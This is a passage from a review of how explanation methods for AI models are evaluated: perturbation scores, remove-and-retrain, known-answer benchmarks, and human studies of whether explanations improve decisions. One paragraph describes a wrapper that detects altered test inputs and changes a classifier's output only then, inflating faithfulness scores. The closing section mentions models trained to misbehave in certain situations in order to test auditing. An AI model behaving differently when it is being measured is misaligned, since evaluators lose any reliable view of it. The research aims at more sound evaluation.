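To draw a deletion curve, a researcher removes features one at a time, starting with the highest ranked in the explanation, and plots the model's output. If the explanation is good, the output falls quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and adds the features in the same order, so a large area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

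The lender's function, 2a + b + 4ab, gives 7 points to the applicant with a job and savings. These are the curves for the two possible rankings:

| Ranked first | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 7 → 1 → 0 | 0 → 2 → 7 |
| Savings | 7 → 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 → 7 |

If straight lines join the points and the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the areas for the first row are 2.25 and 2.75, which gives a score of 0.5. The second row scores −0.5, so the explanation that ranks the job first scores higher. But LIME, removal and all three versions of SHAP rank the job first for this applicant, so they all score 0.5. One of them attributes 5 points to the savings and another attributes none, but this doesn't affect the score because the curves test only the order of the features.

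For text, the usual scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words that support the right answer. Suppose an explanation selects the words r from a text x, and m is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency. If we use the lender's points instead of probabilities, selecting the job gives a comprehensiveness of 7 − 1 = 6 and a sufficiency of 7 − 2 = 5. Selecting the savings gives 5 and 6. Selecting both gives 7 and 0, the best possible result, although the applicant learns nothing from it. To stop selections from scoring well just because they are long, DeYoung and colleagues calculate each score at fixed lengths, using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%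 of words, and average the results.

These are their results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another:

| Word ranking | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
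| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |

The random row is needed to interpret the others. On e-SNLI, random words had better sufficiency than attention, whose score of 0.583 might seem acceptable without that comparison.

LIME had the best scores on both measures in all five datasets where the classifier used BERT. But LIME, like the measures, works by removing words and recording the output, so it is fitted to something very close to the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the areas under the curves directly. An explanation built to do well on a score will usually do well on it, even if the score doesn't measure faithfulness.

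Researchers also use the same names for different quantities. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the model's decision changes, while ERASER measures how far the probability of that decision falls. If the lender requires 3 points, the job and the savings tie under the first measure, because the applicant needs both to get the loan. A high sufficiency score is also good under the first measure but bad in ERASER.

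### Inputs unlike anything in training

The main objection to perturbation scores is that a photograph covered in grey squares, or a sentence with half its words missing, is unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may change for that reason alone.

Suppose nobody in the lender's records had savings without a job. Then 2a + 5b and 2a + b + 4ab, where a stands for having a job and b for having savings, fit the records equally well, because both give 0 points to applicants with neither, 2 to those with only a job and 7 to those with both. Removing the job from an applicant with both lowers her score to 5 under the first formula and to 1 under the second. Removing her savings instead lowers it to 2 under either formula. A deletion test would therefore find that savings matter most to the first model and the job to the second, even though the models differ only on applicants with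 savings and no job, who never appear in the records.

The test correctly distinguishes the two formulas, which do differ, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know how a model treats the applicants it actually gets.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They took a network that recognised 76.7% of ImageNet photographs and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average value. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs like them.

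*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this weakness by adding a wrapper to a text classifier. The wrapper detects when words have been removed from a text and changes the classifier's output only then. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the classifier's F1 score on complete texts stayed at 58.4, but LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.09 to 0.73 and attention's rose from 0.05 to 0.59. On reports of medical trials, even a random explanation's comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65, far above the 0.16 that LIME gets without the wrapper.

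Ordinary changes in training can also shift the scores. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and added a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. SHAP's sufficiency got worse in all five training runs, though the model classified cases as well as before. An arbitrary penalty, made by shuffling the word pairs in the original one, had the same effect. We can't tell from the score whether SHAP became less faithful or the new models handled fragments of text worse.

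Some researchers alter inputs more gently. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) hides parts of the list of numbers that represents each word instead of deleting whole words, because earlier studies found deletion inaccurate. It compares eight attribution methods on nine measures, four of them for faithfulness. On 2,000 film reviews, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input, had the best faithfulness scores overall. Integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations. SHAP agreed best with the words that people had marked, so someone who chose a method for its plausibility would have chosen SHAP rather than DeepLIFT.

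For images, a method called ROAD replaces the removed pixels with more natural-looking values, but the researcher still has to choose how to alter the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, warns that scores depend on the size of the patches removed, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the model's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one.

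### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain). They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method they are assessing, and replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. Then they train new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the method found the informative pixels, the new networks should be inaccurate.

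They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, using a ranking built to put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

Next they assessed 18 versions of attribution methods on photographs of everyday objects, birds and food. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. Averaging the maps, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Methods that squared the values before averaging them, or took their variance, far outperformed random choice.

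One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model from the original. Suppose a lender's model relies on whether an applicant has a job, and almost everyone with a job also has savings. If the lender removes employment from its records and retrains, the new model can use savings and stay accurate. ROAR would then suggest that employment was unimportant to the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both the change of model and the problem of redundant features, but argued that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) regards ROAR more as an indicator of the dataset's key features than as a measure of one model.

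*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) supports the second view with a counterexample. The data have two inputs, and the label always equals the first, while the second is noise. Some models use the first input, and others mistakenly use the second. A correct explanation highlights whichever input the model uses. An explanation that always highlights the first input reveals nothing about the model, yet it gets a better ROAR score than the correct one, because removing the first input always destroys the information about the label.

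ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. When Song and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from bird photographs, retrained networks were still right 62% of the time. When they removed a random rectangle of the same size, the networks were right 5% of the time. Neither removal used information from a model. Blurring an attribution map makes the removed area more like a block and can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Even among unblurred maps, smoothness accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own method's maps brought their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's.

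This bias could explain part of the 2018 result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful techniques tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. ROAR therefore supports the conclusion that new networks can classify images without the pixels that gradients rank highest, but not that gradients are less faithful than random numbers.

### Data with a known answer

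Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating cases where they know the correct explanation. The simplest way is to invent the data. *AGOP-IxG* uses tables with 20 features. In one version, 15 are noise and a weighted sum of the other five determines the class. A feature's true share of the credit is the size of its weight times the distance of its value from the average, divided by the total for all five. Moustafa, in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, built 11 datasets with 48 features each and recorded which features determined each row's label. The benchmark scores an explanation on how many of those features it finds, how many others it includes, and whether it ranks them correctly.

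The weakness of this approach is that the researcher knows what produced the labels, not what the model learned. If the labels come from 2a + b + 4ab but nobody in the data has savings without a job, a model may learn 2a + 5b and never make a mistake. A faithful explanation of that model would credit savings with 5 points, but the benchmark would mark it wrong. *AGOP-IxG* tests only cases that the network classified correctly, about 840 to 921 of every 1,000, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the network used the right features. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a program for generating artificial time series, acknowledges the same risk.

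One way to reduce it is to limit which features predict the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so that only the shape is predictive. Another way is to define the correct explanation by the model's own behaviour. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) changes features and observes the model's output. Because it controls how the data are made, it can change features without creating unnatural inputs.

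Planted shortcuts allow a similar check on more realistic data. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, using a different colour for each class, and trains a separate classifier at each level. Accuracy on images without the block shows how far each classifier still depends on the real content. A good attribution method should assign less importance to that content as this accuracy falls. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text that uses planted words as the shortcut.

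*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) plants shortcuts in data that combine images and text. It then tests explanations only on inputs where the classifier followed the shortcut despite evidence for another answer. Each test case therefore includes evidence that the classifier learned the shortcut, which is better than assuming it did. But a planted block or word is usually simple and in one place. A method that finds it could still miss a reason spread over many weak clues, which may be more typical of a large model.

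### Networks with a known algorithm

The same idea works for explanations of a network's internals. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compares methods for finding circuits. In one task, the network has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

To score a circuit C, they keep it running normally and set everything outside it to the values it would have for a different prompt. Those are values that the network really produces, which is an improvement on grey squares. They then measure m, how strongly the network prefers the right answer to the answer for the other prompt, and calculate

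f = (m(C) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

If the whole network has a preference of 10, the network with every part replaced has 0, and the circuit has 8, then f is 0.8. A circuit can also score above 1, because it may leave out parts that lower the preference for the right answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, both calculated over circuits of many sizes. CPR is the average of f, so higher is better. CMD is the average distance between f and 1, so lower is better. Only CMD penalises a circuit for outperforming the network it is supposed to explain, so it comes closer to measuring faithfulness.

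They also trained a network to complete such sentences with a circuit that they had chosen themselves. For this network they could check directly whether a method ranks the connections in the circuit above the others. The middle column gives the probability that it does so for a random pair, where guessing would give about 0.5:

| Method | Network with a known circuit | GPT-2, CMD |
|---|---|---|
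| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching replaces one connection's value at a time and measures the effect. It had the best CMD on GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples, since it is slow. It also tests connections separately, so it can go wrong when they interact, as the job and the savings do. The two columns come from different networks, so they don't prove that CMD is misleading. A direct test would be to calculate CMD for the network with the known circuit and check whether the best-scoring methods are the ones that recover that circuit.

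A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a network stores a particular quantity. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If researchers replace the stored carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

A method trained with knowledge of the intended quantity scored 76% on Gemma-2, averaged over layers, when that quantity was the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions. Selected neurons scored 63%, selected SAE latents 54%, and swapping the whole activation 43%. SAE latents generally did no better than neurons on the other tasks. For the carried one in addition problems, no method did better than chance on Gemma-2. The methods may have failed, or Gemma-2 may have no such quantity to find, since nobody built it to add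 this way.

### Do the scores agree?

A different kind of score checks an explanation's numbers as well as its order. Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues analyse alongside comprehensiveness, is the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the actual change. The lender's function shows how much the result depends on which features the researcher removes:

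| Removed | Actual fall | Predicted by removal (6 and 5) | Predicted by SHAP (4 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Savings | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 7 | 11 | 7 |

If the researcher removes one feature at a time, the removal method has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 4. If she removes both features together, the removal method has 16 and SHAP has 0. Comprehensiveness can't distinguish the two methods, because both rank the job first. Sarpong and Commey also list completeness (whether the attributions add up) as a measure, but SHAP passes by construction, so passing is not evidence in its favour.

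Different measures can also rank methods differently in experiments. On the five ERASER datasets with a BERT classifier, the gradient always had better comprehensiveness than attention, but attention had better sufficiency on four of them. LIME scored best on both measures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition on the circuit benchmark. One team had the strongest CPR results by combining four methods, while another did especially well on CMD by discarding connections whose effects changed sign from sample to sample.

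Some disagreement is reasonable because the measures test different things, but few fields have so many measures. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. They classified the groups by seven aims, including faithfulness, simplicity, plausibility, and stability under small changes to the input. They also compared 30 earlier reviews and found no agreed way of organising the subject. One scheme has 12 properties and another has three. A researcher who calls a method "faithful" therefore tells readers little unless she also names the measure, explains how she altered the inputs, and gives the result for a random explanation.

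### What would be persuasive

These tests have different enough weaknesses that a combination could be convincing. A known-answer test can show that a method finds the real cause in at least one case, but usually in a simpler model than the one that needs explaining. A perturbation score applies to the real model, but supports only a claim about how that model responds to altered inputs. ROAR adds evidence about where the information is in the data, though this evidence should count for little in a dispute about one particular model.

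Suppose a developer wants to rely on SHAP to explain a chest X-ray classifier. She could add a small marker to some of the training images and train a copy of the classifier on them. After confirming that adding or removing the marker changes the copy's answers, she would check whether SHAP highlights the marker. SHAP should also not highlight it in a second copy that never learned to use it, a stricter requirement than passing a randomization test.

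For the real classifier, she would compare SHAP's perturbation scores with those of random regions of the same size and shape, since Song and colleagues showed how much shape matters. She would also fill the gaps in several ways, chosen before she saw any results. If SHAP beat the random regions with only one kind of filling, she should suspect that the filling caused the difference.

Last, she would use the explanations to predict the effects of realistic changes, such as replacing a pacemaker in the image with ordinary tissue. Simulatability tests use self-explanations to make similar predictions, and Lindsey and colleagues tested one inside a network by swapping Texas for California and getting "Sacramento". Correct predictions about new cases would be the best evidence of the three, because SHAP could not have been fitted to those cases. But they would support SHAP only for this classifier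 and the kinds of change she had tried.

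## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Even if SHAP passed all these tests on the X-ray classifier, its explanations might not help doctors diagnose patients more accurately. Only an experiment with people can show whether they do, and researchers who work on explanations seldom run one. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of research papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 of them had a phrase such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people.

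This is probably an undercount. The search terms didn't include "user study", so the search would have missed *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which reports experiments that recruited 1,626 people. But Suh and colleagues point out that even ten times as many studies would be only 7% of the papers. Many of the studies they found were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't give the number of participants, and many asked people little more than whether they found the output explainable, which is a question about plausibility.

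### The right comparison

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare decisions made with an AI's prediction and explanation to decisions made with the prediction alone, because the prediction may account for all of the benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map explaining it. The prediction alone accounts for 5.2 of the six percentage points gained, and the other 0.8 could easily be chance.

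If people decide more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone, that doesn't prove the explanations helped them judge the predictions. Suppose a model gives right advice in 84 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an explanation only makes people more likely to agree with it. They accept 97% of the right advice instead of 95%, and 50% of the wrong advice instead of 40%. They gain 1.7 correct decisions and lose 1.6, so their accuracy hardly changes. If the model is right in 95 cases, they gain 1.9 and lose 0.5 from the same shift, and the explanation looks useful even though it only made them agree more often.

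Experimenters can detect this by reporting results separately for right and wrong advice. The results for wrong advice measure overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) could not measure overreliance because its participants received only correct advice. In such a study, anything that makes people more trusting will raise their accuracy.

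Bansal and colleagues examined eight earlier studies in which explanations appeared to improve people's performance, and found that in all eight the model alone did better than people with its help. In one study, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time unaided and 75% with explained predictions. The model alone was right 87% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying its answers.

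### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose between set answers. AI predictions with explanations improved performance over no support by a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person given predictions and explanations would outscore about 70% of people with no support.

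Compared with AI-only support, the SMD was just 0.09, so the average person with explanations would outscore about 54% of people who saw only predictions. Where no effect exists, that figure is 50%. The table gives this second comparison for all the studies and for some groups of them:

| Explained AI compared with AI-only support | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
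| Studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they had later excluded participants from the analysis. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The better evidence is therefore compatible with a small benefit, no benefit or a very small harm.

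The differences between explanation types in the last three rows are well within what chance could produce (p = 0.49), so they aren't good evidence that feature attributions work and counterfactuals don't. The intervals are also wide enough that the analysis could have missed a real difference. Haag suspects that how well an explanation matches the task matters more than its type, which is plausible, but this analysis didn't test it.

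Explanations seem to have made little difference either way in most of these experiments. An average near zero could hide large benefits in some and large harms in others, and there is some sign of this, since chance would explain only about half the variation between results. But most of the rest came from five of the 68 comparisons, and when Haag removed them, the average stayed almost the same, at 0.10.

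*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used a stricter standard, testing whether people working with AI do better than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate. Across 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, the combination did worse, with an SMD of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). It tended to meet the standard when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than Haag's because it comes from comparing experiments that may differ in many other ways.

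### Feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same experiments in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that most participants had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 studies told participants which answers were right.

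People working with an AI tended to outperform the better of the human alone and the AI alone when they had both explanations and feedback (standardized mean difference, SMD, 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (SMD −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11). Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations.

This makes sense, because people who find out which answers were wrong can learn what the explanations of wrong answers look like. Users of Jacovi and Goldberg's artificial system, for example, could learn to distrust highlighted punctuation. But the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the few studies that provided it may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call their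 evidence tentative and ask for experiments that vary the feedback.

A much larger analysis of generative AI found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002), but the explanations may not be the reason. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, which AI agents had found and coded. They measured the gain over people working alone, so it includes whatever the AI's answers contributed. The systems that gave explanations may also have been more accurate or used for different tasks. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments.

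### Persuasion

To give explanations a fair chance, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions from a law school admission test. They earned more for correct answers and learned after each answer whether it was right.

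One group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually words that LIME had highlighted, either for the model's answer alone or for both possible answers. Some participants instead saw phrases that a researcher had picked out, to test whether better explanations would help.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was better than either alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were right 88% of the time. None of the explanations, including those prepared by a person, significantly improved accuracy over showing just the model's answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

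The reason is that, on the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the example of 100 cases. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept advice regardless of its quality. They noticed a possible cause in a pilot study. If the highlights covered only the positive opening of a review, a reader could easily stop there and miss the negative ending.

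Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by about five points when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on these reviews without help, and the researchers think participants may have learned from this to rely on it less. That suggests feedback matters. But all the groups received feedback, and explanations still added nothing overall, so feedback is evidently not enough to make an explanation useful.

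On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the best explanations said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A researcher who relied on this survey would have recommended the explanations, even though they didn't improve participants' decisions.

Explanations may persuade professionals too. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described to them. Explanations made no difference when the recommendation was right. When it was wrong and came with an explanation based on the patient's features, clinicians chose correctly 26% of the time, compared with 36% when they had no recommendation. No other type of explanation led to a significant drop. Part of the ten-point drop must be due to the wrong recommendation itself, so it is uncertain how much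 the explanation contributed.

### Misreading and overload

Another possibility is that people fail to notice what an explanation reveals. Readable models are a good test of this because their explanations are certain to be faithful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 people in four experiments estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and distance from the subway, and a linear formula's prediction. Some people also saw the formula and its weights, which were hidden from others, who served as the AI-only control. The formula used either two of the facts or all eight, but both versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment.

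In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the formula with two weights guessed its predictions best, so they understood it by the standard of simulatability. But their estimates followed the model no more closely than the estimates of people who saw the black box that used eight facts, even though following it would have made them more accurate.

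The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected the prediction less than people who didn't, even though seeing the bathroom weight put them in a good position to notice the problem. A second experiment with 750 people, using prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

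Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and seeing the formula was essentially no longer a disadvantage for them. Across the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's estimates and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

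The participants were members of the public who were new to the formula, and an estate agent who used it every day might do better. Still, the experiments expose a gap in the argument for readable models. A judge who could easily find a flaw in Rudin's rule list when examining it may miss that flaw while deciding a case, when there are other things to look at.

Clinicians in a randomised study missed this kind of flaw in an AI model. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three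 with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their starting level when they were shown the standard model's predictions with explanations. Like the six points in the neurosurgeons' study, this gain includes the benefit of the prediction itself. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, an improvement that was not statistically significant.

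The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps offered as explanations plainly showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who ignored the model for this reason would have returned to her starting accuracy. The heat maps probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy by making the model more persuasive, because people who saw them did no worse than those who didn't. It seems more likely that many clinicians didn't recognise what the maps meant for the prediction, a difficulty that Ghassemi and colleagues had warned about.

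### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh effort against reward when deciding whether to rely on a prediction. They can accept the prediction with no effort, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the prediction. On this account, they check only if the reward justifies the effort. Some other researchers have treated overreliance as a fixed weakness of human thinking, suggesting that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust, or that people anchor on the prediction and don't move far from it.

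This could account for many of the disappointing results, because checking an explanation often takes as much work as doing the task. In one earlier experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation listed the ingredients with their calories, so checking it meant estimating the calories of each one. The theory predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easy.

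Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the prediction with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. Participants didn't learn during the test whether their answers were right.

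In the first of five studies, 340 people worked on mazes of three sizes. Half saw the suggestion with the highlighted path, and half saw the suggestion alone. The path made no difference to overreliance on 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 grids, although the researchers had expected it to help on the 25 by 25 ones. On 50 by 50 grids, where finding the exit without help is slow, people with the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often.

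The later studies also varied how hard the explanation was to check and how much a correct answer paid. Some participants received the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is harder to follow than a line. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones earned more money. This last result is hard to explain if overreliance is a fixed bias.

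Researchers have also tried making people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that this reduced overreliance in an earlier study, but that people also rejected more correct advice. By contrast, an explanation that shows a path through a maze helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

The highlighted path in the maze studies nearly proves the answer, and a person can check it against the maze without knowing anything about the AI. Few explanations of real models have this advantage. The AI was simulated, so there was no real model for the path to describe faithfully. SHAP values describe what a model's prediction depended on, so a doctor who checks them carefully still doesn't learn whether the patient has pneumonia. The maze studies are therefore good evidence for showing people material that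 makes an answer easy to verify, but much weaker evidence for showing them feature attributions.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can give reasons that a person can check in this way, such as the scan findings that point to a diagnosis. They can also give convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis. The prediction tests of self-explanations described earlier can't show whether such reasons help people more than they mislead them, because the tests used other language models in place of human readers.

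*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others had help from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning leading to it (a chain of thought).

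| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses with justifications | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's chain of thought did 7.2 points better than those who saw only its diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). This benefit was much larger than the average in Haag's analysis, and overreliance did not increase. Spitzer and colleagues believe the written reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

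But the groups also received different advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses, and a radiologist who copied every one would have scored five points higher with the chain of thought than with the bare diagnosis. To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the different advice, the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, and the chain of thought still had an advantage. It had no significant effect when they looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They note that this second analysis leaves out the patients for whom the AI's help mattered most. But it is closer to the comparison with AI-only support, in which both groups see the same answer.

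The results for the list of five diagnoses suggest that a format can mislead doctors even if it resembles the way they normally reason. When the list's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists still adopted it most of the time. Length alone can't be the reason, since the lists averaged 209 words and the chains of thought 189. Radiologists' willingness to follow a diagnosis also depended far more on whether the diagnosis was right than on whether the explanation was. They therefore don't seem to have been using the explanations to check the diagnoses, since faulty reasoning should then have made them less willing to follow the advice.

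Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law questions avoids the problem of unequal advice, because participants in every AI group saw the same answers from the model. Some also saw a justification of one or two sentences, which a researcher had written or condensed from a test-preparation book. These justifications were fluent and relevant, much like those of a good language model, but they made no significant difference to the number of questions people got right. An experimenter could repeat this design with today's models by showing all the doctors the same fixed diagnoses, including some wrong ones, and showing only half of them the model's reasoning.

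## Do explanations help developers and auditors find faults?

Explanations might help a developer who suspects that a model is faulty, even where they don't help a doctor who uses a model to decide about a patient. The doctor may have a few minutes, while the developer can spend days on the model, run it on any input and search the data it learned from.

Researchers usually test whether explanations help people find faults by planting a fault themselves. They train a model to rely on an irrelevant cue, or to behave badly in certain situations, and confirm that it does so. Then they ask investigators to say what is wrong with the model, give only some of them an explanation tool, and count how many in each group get it right. Since the researchers know the answer, they can tell a correct diagnosis from one that is plausible but wrong. A fair comparison also includes the easier methods a developer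 would otherwise use, such as questioning a language model.

### Bugs in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of bug in image classifiers. For one, they put every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal they had been paired with, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tested put much of the weight on the background, as a faithful explanation should.

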